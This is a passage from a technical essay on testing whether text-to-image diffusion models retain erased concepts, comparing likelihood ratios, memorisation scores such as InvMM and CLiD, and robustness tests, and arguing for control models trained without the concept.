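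Using the same noise for both predictions matters a great deal. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the squared norm of a noise vector varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 181. Where the network can predict little of the noise, its squared error varies about as much, which could easily hide a difference of a few nats. If two errors have the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$, their difference has standard deviation

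$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The difference between two estimates, each with standard deviation $s$, has a standard deviation of $1.41s$ if their noise is independent. If sharing the noise gives them a correlation of 0.99, this falls to $0.14s$, and the same precision takes a hundredth as many draws. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) found that thousands of unpaired draws were too imprecise to distinguish image classes reliably, while differences between paired draws were far more consistent.

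More draws do not remove a second source of error. Each log-likelihood equals its lower bound $B$ plus an unknown gap $g$ of at least zero, so

$$\log p_1-\log p_2=(B_1-B_2)+(g_1-g_2)$$

The difference between the bounds can be higher or lower than the true log-likelihood ratio, and can even have the wrong sign. Suppose, as an invented example, that the bounds are −24,000 and −24,050 nats, so the first is 50 nats higher. If the log-likelihoods are 20 and 100 nats above their bounds, they are −23,980 and −23,950, and the second is 30 nats higher.

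Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* that the formula is exact for a perfect denoiser, but acknowledge that for a trained network the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The errors in the estimates are more likely to cancel when comparing two prompts in one network than when comparing two networks, especially if erasure has damaged one of them. Computing both log-likelihoods with the ODE avoids this problem but takes much more computation.

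### An example with invented numbers

The log-likelihoods below, in nats, are invented. They are for an original model, a copy from which a developer tried to erase churches, and a model trained like the original but without images of churches.

| Image | Original | After erasure | Trained without churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | −24,000 | −24,130 | −24,200 |
| Kitchen | −23,600 | −23,720 | −23,605 |
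| Clear sky | −20,500 | −20,615 | −20,502 |

In the original model, the raw likelihood of the clear sky is 3,500 nats higher than that of the church, although the model has learned both. Raw likelihood also makes the erasure look fairly successful. The erasure lowered the church's likelihood by 130 nats, which is most of the 200-nat gap between the original model and the model trained without churches.

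But the kitchen lost 120 nats as well. With the kitchen as the reference image, the erasure ratio for the church is only 10 nats, so nearly all of the loss came from general damage to the model. The held-out ratio leads to the same conclusion. Subtracting the kitchen's ratio from the church's gives 195 nats for the original model and 185 for the erased one, so the erased model has kept about 95 per cent of the advantage from training on churches.

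### Does the text account for the image?

The prompt ratio has the most experimental support. Li and colleagues used it to turn Stable Diffusion 2.0 into an image classifier without further training. Their method, Diffusion Classifier, adds noise to a photograph, measures the network's error with a prompt for each class, and picks the class with the lowest average error. Since every prompt is scored on the same image, the effects of the image's smoothness and texture largely cancel when the scores are compared.

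The table shows the percentage of images that each method classified correctly. CLIP and OpenCLIP are networks trained to match images with text.

| Images | Diffusion Classifier | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 75.6 | 97.3 |
| Pet breeds | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| Aircraft models | 26.4 | 19.3 | 42.3 |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 61.4 per cent is far above chance. The ratio can therefore distinguish photographs of different kinds of object, which typicality tests and complexity corrections mostly failed to do on CIFAR-100. But the tasks differ, because Diffusion Classifier receives a list of candidate names and always picks one, even if the model has learned none of them.

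It is also less sensitive to how objects are related. On Winoground, a test that pairs captions containing the same words in a different order, it scored 38.5 per cent overall, compared with 33.0 for OpenCLIP and 25 for guessing. When the captions differed in a relation, such as who sits and who stands, it scored 29.2.

Li and colleagues gave every noise level equal weight, which affects how far these results support a likelihood check. In a separate test with DiT, an image generator trained on ImageNet, equal weights classified 77.5 per cent of images correctly, while the weights from the true lower bound on the likelihood gave 71.6 per cent. The score that classifies images best is therefore not the best estimate of the likelihood ratio.

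The method also works on images unlike the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.0's training images were filtered for size, appearance and safe content, and none of the CIFAR-10 test images would pass those filters, largely because they are so small. A high prompt ratio therefore shows that a caption fits an image, but it doesn't show that the image resembles the training data.

Kong and colleagues applied a related score to the ARO benchmark, in which a model has to pick out an image's true caption from versions with rearranged words. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score was right in 69.1 per cent of the cases about relations between objects, compared with 51.4 per cent for an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder. An earlier method that used only the denoising error with each caption was right in 50.0 per cent. The score's accuracy ranged from 84.1 per cent for "wearing" to 14.3 per cent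 for "covered in".

These figures come from a variant of the prompt ratio that measures how far the caption moves the network's prediction:

$$\tfrac12\int_0^T\left|\frac{d\lambda_t}{dt}\right|\mathbb E_\epsilon\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,dt$$

For a perfect denoiser, this variant has the same average over matching images and captions as the log-likelihood ratio, and it varies less between noise draws, but it can never be negative. Suppose the true noise in one coordinate is 0, the network predicts 0.2 without a prompt, and a wrong prompt moves the prediction to 0.7. The log-likelihood ratio falls because the squared error grows by 0.45. The variant rises by 0.25, as if the prompt had been informative, so an inversion check needs the log-likelihood ratio instead.

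Kong and colleagues also divide the score between parts of the image and between words. To isolate "church", one can compare "a church by a lake" with the same caption without that word. A map of the result shows whether the word helps the network with the building or only with the sky.

### How large can a prompt ratio be?

For a model whose unprompted density is the average of its prompted densities, Bayes' theorem sets a limit:

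$$\log\frac{p(z_0\mid c)}{p(z_0)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid z_0)}{p(c)}\le-\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of the prompt. If the prompt describes one image in a thousand, the ratio cannot exceed 6.9 nats, and for a caption that occurs once in 600 million, the limit is about 20 nats. Both limits are small compared with log-likelihoods in the tens of thousands. A measured ratio far above the limit would mean that the network's predictions with and without the prompt are inconsistent.

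Such inconsistency may be common for training images. Zhai et al. (2024), in *Membership Inference on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy*, report that text-to-image models tend to overfit the connection between an image and its caption. They use this for membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular image was in the training data. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) gives their measure, CLiD, as

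$$\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Bigl[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_0)-\epsilon\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

where $c_0$ is the image's own caption and $c$ is a different condition. A high value means that the image's own caption helps the network more than the alternative does. CLiD combines this difference with the error under the original caption, and either applies a threshold or trains a classifier on the results. Zhai et al. claim that it significantly outperforms earlier methods on several data distributions and dataset sizes, and that it still works when developers use early stopping or data augmentation to limit overfitting. The 2026 paper builds on CLiD with the hypothesis that a training image's caption is closer to the best possible prompt for it than an unseen image's caption is.

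If CLiD works as claimed, a high prompt ratio could mean either that the model has learned what churches look like or that it has memorised one picture with its caption. A test of a concept should therefore use photographs taken after the training data was collected, with newly written captions.

### Comparing a model before and after erasure

No one seems to have published an erasure ratio based on likelihoods. The closest measure is in *AEGIS* (2026), which compares the noise a model predicts before and after erasure. It suggests that successful erasure should substantially change the noise predicted for the erased concept. *AEGIS* also measures distances between concepts in the original model, and between ordinary and adversarial prompts in the model after erasure.

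Like Kong and colleagues' variant, a distance between the original and altered models' predictions cannot show whether the altered model became better or worse at predicting the noise. A large distance could also come from general damage to the model. The erasure ratio compares both predictions with the noise that was added, then subtracts the change on reference images.

The prompt matters because, as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues pointed out, erasure may only steer the model away from a concept instead of removing it. Computing the erasure ratio with the caption and again with an empty prompt would help to separate these cases. If only the captioned version shows a loss, the erasure probably changed how the model responds to text and left its knowledge of the images in place.

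Choosing the reference images is harder. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how erasing one concept affects a model's ability to generate others, using a classifier to judge the pictures. Some concepts were sensitive to erasing any other concept. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, these included bell cotes, the small structures that hold bells on a church roof. If bell cotes were the reference images for erasing churches, they would also lose a lot of likelihood, and subtracting their loss would hide a real effect on churches.

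Reference images also need to match the concept images in smoothness. Suppose, as an extreme case, that erasure destroys the network, so that it always predicts zero noise. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best possible error was 0.91 in a textured area and 0.09 in a smooth one, on a scale where predicting zero gives 1. Destroying the network therefore raises the error by 0.09 in the textured area and by 0.91 in the smooth one. The error would rise about ten times as much for a parachute in a clear sky as for a crowded street, even though the network had completely lost the ability to predict noise in both.

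### Training a model without the concept

The held-out ratio includes the control that the erasure experiments lacked, a model that never learned the concept. For ideal models, its size follows from a simple formula. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the training images show churches. The full distribution is then a mixture of church images, with density $p_C$, and the rest, with density $p_{\text{without}}$. Ignoring prompts, the held-out ratio is

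$$\log\left[(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{p_C(z_0)}{p_{\text{without}}(z_0)}\right]$$

If one image in a hundred shows a church, a picture that certainly does not show one has a ratio of $\ln 0.99$, or about −0.01 nats. A church picture that is $e^{200}$ times denser under $p_C$ has a ratio of about 195 nats. The ratio can be much larger than a prompt ratio because knowing how churches look helps predict thousands of values, while the word "church" only identifies the kind of picture.

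The formula can also be used to test the method, since pictures of other subjects should have ratios very close to zero. If a picture of a kitchen had a ratio of 50 nats, the two models would differ in some way unrelated to churches. Training two models on the same data with different random starting values would show how large such differences normally are.

Training a second Stable Diffusion takes a lot of compute, but one could run the experiment with small models trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out one class at a time. One could also use these models to test whether checks that need less compute can detect the missing class.

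### Limits that a ratio does not remove

How informative a likelihood ratio is depends on its reference model. In the comparison by Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, Glow models had an AUROC on house numbers of 0.754 with PNG as the reference compressor and 0.950 with FLIF, a more efficient format. Different groups trained the two Glow models, so the compressor may not explain the whole gap. With a randomly initialised network as the reference, nearly every image would get a large positive ratio, including kinds of image the trained model had never seen. A reference that is too similar to the tested model is also uninformative. As the local model's window grows, the local model approaches the full model, and the ratio approaches 1 for every image.

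On images far from both models' training data, the ratio may be mostly error, because training does little to control what either network predicts there. If each log-likelihood has an independent error of 300 nats, their difference has an error of about 424 nats, more than twice the 200-nat effect in the invented example. But the errors may not be independent. When Ren and colleagues scored MNIST digits with two models trained on clothing, most of the log-ratios were close to zero, so the models' errors had largely cancelled because they shared an architecture and had similar training data.

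The prompt ratio should handle at least one negative control correctly. A network that always predicts zero noise makes the same prediction with every prompt, so its prompt ratio is exactly zero for every image. But a model that has learned what churches look like but not the word for them would also score about zero, so a low prompt ratio does not show that the model lacks a concept.

A ratio also doesn't measure how often either model would generate an image. Suppose one model produces churches with probability $10^{-12}$ and another with probability $10^{-99}$, and both have the same distribution over church images. The log-ratio is then about 200 nats for every church image, yet even the first model has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a church in a billion attempts.

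## Does it help to measure how much of the noise space produces the image?

How often a sampler would generate an image depends on every noise vector that leads to it, but inversion returns only one of them.

### Density at a point and probability of a region

Suppose a model's noise has two coordinates, and inversion returns (1, 1) for image A and (1, −1) for image B. Both vectors have a squared norm of 2, the average for this noise prior, so they look equally typical. Suppose also that the model produces A, or a copy that looks the same, from any noise vector within 0.3 of (1, 1), but produces B only from vectors within 0.003 of (1, −1).

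| Image | NLL of recovered noise | Radius of the region | Probability of generating the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.84 nats | 0.3 | 1.7 in 100 |
| B | 2.84 nats | 0.003 | 1.7 in 1,000,000 |

The sampler generates A 10,000 times as often as B, but the NLL of the recovered noise does not reflect this difference. In the 16,384 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, even a 0.1 per cent increase in the radius of a small region multiplies its volume by about 13 million.

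The image log-likelihood does take this into account, because its volume term records how the flow stretches the space around the image. If a "copy" is any array within a small volume $V$ around $z_0$, then

$$P(\text{copy of } z_0)\approx p_0(z_0)\,V$$

If $V$ is the same for every image, this probability ranks images in the same order as the likelihood. So a CIFAR-10 model that gives a house number a higher density than a photograph is also more likely to generate a near-exact copy of the house number than of the photograph. Both events are too rare to observe. House numbers still don't appear in ordinary samples because, as a whole, they occupy too little volume.

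For a concept such as churches, the relevant region contains every noise vector that produces a picture of a church. The simplest way to estimate the region's probability is to generate pictures and count the churches. If none appear in 10,000 samples, the probability is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it could be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-50}$.

### Fitting a distribution of noise vectors

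Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, proposed a score for regions that are too small to find by sampling. They wanted to know how strongly a model has memorised a particular image. Their measure, InvMM, looks for a whole distribution $q$ of noise vectors that reproduce the image, and asks how close $q$ can come to the noise prior $p$:

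$$\min_q\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{such that every draw from } q \text{ reproduces the image}$$

A low score means strong memorisation. The test for whether an output counts as a copy uses SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images.

The score has a direct interpretation. Let $R$ be the set of all noise vectors that produce a copy, $P(R)$ its probability under the prior, and $p_R$ the prior restricted to $R$. For any $q$ that lies entirely inside $R$,

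$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_R)-\ln P(R)\;\ge\;-\ln P(R)$$

If a distribution $q$ has a divergence of $K$ nats, the region therefore has a probability of at least $e^{-K}$. This is about one draw in 22,000 for 10 nats and one in 485 million for 20 nats. The best possible $q$ is $p_R$, for which the bound is exact. The ideal score is the logarithm of a probability, so it does not depend on the coordinates as long as the definition of a copy stays the same.

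This kind of score also works for the network that always predicts zero noise. The noise it recovers has nearly the highest possible density, but its sampler magnifies every error in that noise about 15-fold. Keeping the compressed values within roughly 0.1 of their targets would therefore require a Gaussian $q$ with a standard deviation of 0.0068, which carries a penalty of about 73,600 nats.

### How the fitting works

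The method rests on a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x_0)\ge -L_{\text{denoise}}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-L_{\text{prompt}}$$

$L_{\text{denoise}}$ measures how badly the network recovers the image when the added noise comes from $q$. $L_{\text{prompt}}$ applies only to text-to-image models and penalises prompts that do not resemble natural language. In ordinary training $q$ is the noise prior, so its divergence from the prior is zero. Ma and colleagues let $q$ move away from the prior until the denoising error is low enough for the model to copy the image, then report the divergence this required.

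They restrict $q$ to a Gaussian with a separate mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each coordinate, which gives a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\ln\sigma_i^2-1\right)$$

Even a small restriction produces a large divergence when it applies to every coordinate. With all means at 0 and all standard deviations at 0.9, the divergence in Stable Diffusion 1.4's noise space is about 170 nats, which guarantees only that the probability is at least $10^{-74}$.

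The algorithm starts with $q$ equal to the prior and minimises the denoising error plus $\lambda$ times the divergence. If the error stops falling, it halves $\lambda$, which lets $q$ move further from the prior. Otherwise it raises $\lambda$ slightly at each step. It also generates images from random draws and stops once they copy the target, because continuing would make the divergence larger than necessary. An image gets an infinite score if the algorithm does not succeed within 2,000 steps.

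The method performed worse without this balancing. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, it failed on 92.4 per cent of images from CelebAHQ, a collection of face photographs, and on 99.7 per cent from FFHQ. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0, it copied every image but gave larger scores, which understate memorisation.

A Gaussian extends over the whole noise space, so some of its draws will usually fall outside $R$. If a share $s$ of them produce copies, the guarantee weakens to

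$$P(R)\ge \exp\!\left(-\frac{K+h(s)}{s}\right),\qquad h(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

For $K=10$, the guaranteed probability falls from one in 22,000 to one in 96,000 when $s=0.9$, and to one in 1.9 billion when $s=0.5$. A published score should therefore come with the number of test draws and the share that produced copies.

### How well the score finds memorised images

Ma and colleagues tested InvMM on two sets of images that models are known to reproduce. The first was 99 training images that had turned up in a million random samples from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They compared these with 1,000 other training images. The second was 76 training images that earlier work had extracted from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they compared these with 50 ordinary ones.

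| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, detected at 1% false alarms | Stable Diffusion 1.4, AUROC | Stable Diffusion 1.4, detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising loss | 0.981 | 41% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Change in likelihood when the image is left out of training | 0.418 | 0% | | |
| InvMM | 0.997 | 90% | 0.994 | 84% |
| InvMM with the training caption | | | 1.000 | 100% |

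InvMM is clearly better than the ordinary loss on CIFAR-10. On Stable Diffusion, the two do equally well when both have the training caption. Without the caption, InvMM has to search for a suitable prompt along with the noise. The prompts it finds are blends of word embeddings that no user could type, but they can reveal copies that the caption does not trigger.

In a related experiment, Ma and colleagues optimised only the prompt and drew the noise from the ordinary prior. For 61 of the 76 images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 then produced a copy from every one of 100 noise vectors at one or more of seven guidance settings. For these images, nearly the whole noise space leads to a copy once the prompt is right. The model copied none of the 50 ordinary images. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers removed duplicates from the training data, produced similar pictures but no copies.

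The numerical values are harder to interpret. The supplement to the final version, *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2025), plots scores for 250 faces on an axis from 0 to 1.25. These cannot be total nats, because each face would then make up at least 29 per cent of the model's output. They are presumably averages over the model's 12,288 coordinates. If so, a score of 0.1 means about 1,229 nats, and the guaranteed probability is too small to be useful. The scores may still rank images, but they do not measure how often the model would generate each one.

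The evidence for the ranking is also mixed. Ma and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring images with those that appeared in 10,000 samples. After unusually long training on 250 faces, 181 of the faces appeared in the samples. The published overlap implies that 131 of these were among the 181 lowest scores, which is no better than the average from picking 181 of the 250 faces at random. The result was much better when they repeated 250 faces 15 times each in a training set of 2,500. Of the 245 faces that appeared, 237 were among the 245 lowest scores, compared with about 24 if chosen at random from the whole training set. InvMM seems to separate heavily duplicated images from ordinary ones, but not to rank the images in a small, overtrained set.

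### Copying one church and knowing what churches look like

Memorising a picture of a church is different from knowing what churches look like. Suppose one in every hundred pictures from a model shows a church, drawn with equal probability from $10^{50}$ distinguishable churches. The ideal score is then about 120 nats for any particular church, but only 4.6 nats for "some church". Another model might have memorised a single photograph of a church and produce it once in every hundred samples. That photograph scores 4.6 nats, even though the model may be unable to draw any other church.

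Ma and colleagues' results show the same difference. Their inversion method failed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, even with $\lambda$ at 0, although the model had been trained on that dataset. They suggest that the model is too small to memorise every image. An infinite score therefore does not show that a model has not learned what an image depicts.

A finite score also doesn't show that a model has seen the image. In a test of a model trained on 6,000 FFHQ faces, some of the 600 faces from outside the training set scored as more strongly memorised than some of the training faces, and the model reproduced these outside faces almost exactly. The supplement also says that everything can be inverted in Stable Diffusion.

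One could adapt the measure to a concept such as "church" by replacing the copy detector with a church classifier. The ideal score would then be the negative log probability of generating any church. But churches probably come from many separate parts of the noise space, which a single Gaussian cannot cover. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian is too simple even for copies of one image.

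Even an accurate probability would need a baseline. Any image classifier makes mistakes, and a model that never saw a church might still produce a few buildings that look like one. Deciding whether one church in a million samples indicates knowledge requires measuring how often a model trained without churches appears to produce one.

### How much of the picture does the test supply?

Tests of erased models differ in how much information about the concept they give the model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran several of these tests on the same models. They searched for text inputs, and they also had the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps before the erased model ran the rest. They also blanked out a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept.

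| Test | Unmodified | UCE | ESD-x | Gradient ascent | Task vectors | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for text inputs | | 71.2 | 65.9 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Original model does 5 steps | 78.0 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Original model does 10 steps | 78.0 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 21.2 |
| Fill in the middle | 77.7 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 61.7 | 66.8 | 63.8 |

Filling in the middle of the picture hardly distinguishes the methods, unlike the text search. The blank square covers only 19 per cent of the picture, and the classifier is also given the rest of the original, so a high classification rate is weak evidence of what the erased model can still generate.

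STEREO's result depends on the test, since it looks thorough after 5 steps but much less so after 10. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also found cases where adding noise during sampling brought back churches that the text search had not. They recommend using varied tests, and their results support that. But a control would still be needed even if the tests agreed, because several tests could all return a concept that the model never learned.

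Inversion gives the model even more of the picture than filling in the middle does. The recovered noise has as many coordinates as the compressed image, so it can hold the whole picture. In *M-ErasureBench*, when the erased model itself inverted the picture with an empty prompt, the erased concept reappeared in over 92 per cent of cases for every erasure method. *M-ErasureBench* describes this as the most severe vulnerability, but the result could also mean that almost any model would score high on this test.

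Xiang and colleagues changed their position on this question in 2026. In March, Xiang and colleagues called successful reconstruction with an empty prompt "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. By August, after a randomly initialised network had passed such a test, Xiang and colleagues no longer accepted resemblance alone as evidence. Their new method penalises paths on which the squared norm falls far below its expected value,

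$$\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,d$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. They report that this suppresses the false reconstructions.

This is an improvement, but a randomly initialised network is easy to reject because it has not learned edges, textures or skies. A network trained on everything except churches has learned all of these, and could follow paths with ordinary norms and still reconstruct a church. The test needs to be tried on such a network.

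### Models that never learned the concept

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) ran a control of this kind for a different test in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used textual inversion, which learns an embedding for a new "word" from example pictures without changing the model's weights. To check that the method could not invent a concept, they trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, one with all the digit classes and one with a class missing. Textual inversion worked significantly worse on the class that the second model was not trained on. They found the same pattern when they compared concepts common in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data with concepts probably absent from it.

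The control makes the results on erased models more convincing. After erasure with ESD, a classifier recognised churches in 0.8 per cent of images generated with an ordinary prompt and in 87.4 per cent of those generated with the learned word. But the control used small pictures of digits. Textual inversion performed "significantly worse" in it, though it may not have failed completely.

The result also doesn't carry over to inversion into noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a learned word is 768 numbers that must work with many random noise vectors, so the model has to supply most of the picture, whereas a recovered noise vector is 16,384 numbers fitted to a single picture.

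*Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a text-to-image model trained only on photographs, without any painting-related content. After a small adapter was trained on a few works by an artist, the model could imitate the artist's style. A model that regains Van Gogh's style through brief retraining after the style was erased may therefore be learning it from the new examples rather than recovering what it knew before. How quickly it relearns the style is informative only when compared with how quickly a model that never knew the style learns it.

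Researchers could also use the photograph-only model as a control for inversion, by inverting Van Gogh paintings with the same solver, number of steps and score as for the erased models. If it reproduced the paintings just as accurately and from equally typical noise, the inversion results for the erased models would not show that those models retain information about Van Gogh.

### Matching images for compressibility

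If the concept images are unusually plain or detailed, the measurement needs both a control model and reference images that match the concept images in smoothness, as with the erasure ratio.

Researchers could match them by file size. They could resize all the pictures to the same resolution, save them as PNG files, and pair each picture of a church with several pictures of other subjects whose file sizes are within, say, 2 per cent of its own. For Stable Diffusion, they should first pass every picture through the autoencoder, because the encoder discards fine detail that would otherwise affect the match.

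Pictures with the same file size can contain different amounts of plain area, where inversion errors concentrate. For example, a crowd under a clear sky might produce a file the same size as an evenly textured brick wall. The pictures should therefore also have similar amounts of plain area, and the same camera processing where possible.

The test then has four groups of scores, for churches and matched pictures under a model trained with churches and one trained without them:

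$$\Delta=(\text{church}-\text{matched})_{\text{with}}-(\text{church}-\text{matched})_{\text{without}}$$

If $\Delta$ is no larger than the usual difference between two models trained on the same data, the score does not detect knowledge of churches. When the score is a log-likelihood, $\Delta$ is the held-out ratio corrected with matched reference images. The same design also works for reconstruction error, the NLL of the recovered noise, or InvMM.

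Removing a concept from the training data takes care. Churches, for example, appear in the background of street scenes and wedding photographs whose captions never mention them. Near-duplicates have to be removed too. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the score based on leaving an image out of training did worse than guessing, possibly because other copies of the same image often remained.

### Cheaper controls

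The small CIFAR-10 models suggested for the held-out ratio, each trained without one class, could also test the other scores. Such models take little compute to train. Ma and colleagues used a single graphics processor for all their experiments, including training several face models. If a score failed to detect the missing class, there would be little reason to trust it on Stable Diffusion. Success would be less conclusive, because a small pixel model has no autoencoder, prompts or guidance.

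To test a large existing model, researchers can use concepts newer than its training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in 2022, so its training data cannot include a building designed and completed in 2025. Researchers could invert photographs of the building and compare the scores with those of matched photographs of older buildings. This requires no more computation than ordinary inversion. However, a new building has doors, windows and walls like those of thousands of older ones, so the test works best with several new concepts, some very unlike anything in the training data.

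The same photographs can also be used to test whether the score changes when the model learns the building. After scoring them, researchers could fine-tune the model on other views of the building and score the original photographs again. A second copy, fine-tuned for as long on a different subject, would show how much the scores change from fine-tuning alone. If learning the building makes no further difference, the score is unlikely to detect when a model has lost a concept. Fine-tuning on a few pictures may teach a concept differently from months of training on millions, so this test is more reliable for ruling out a score than for validating one.
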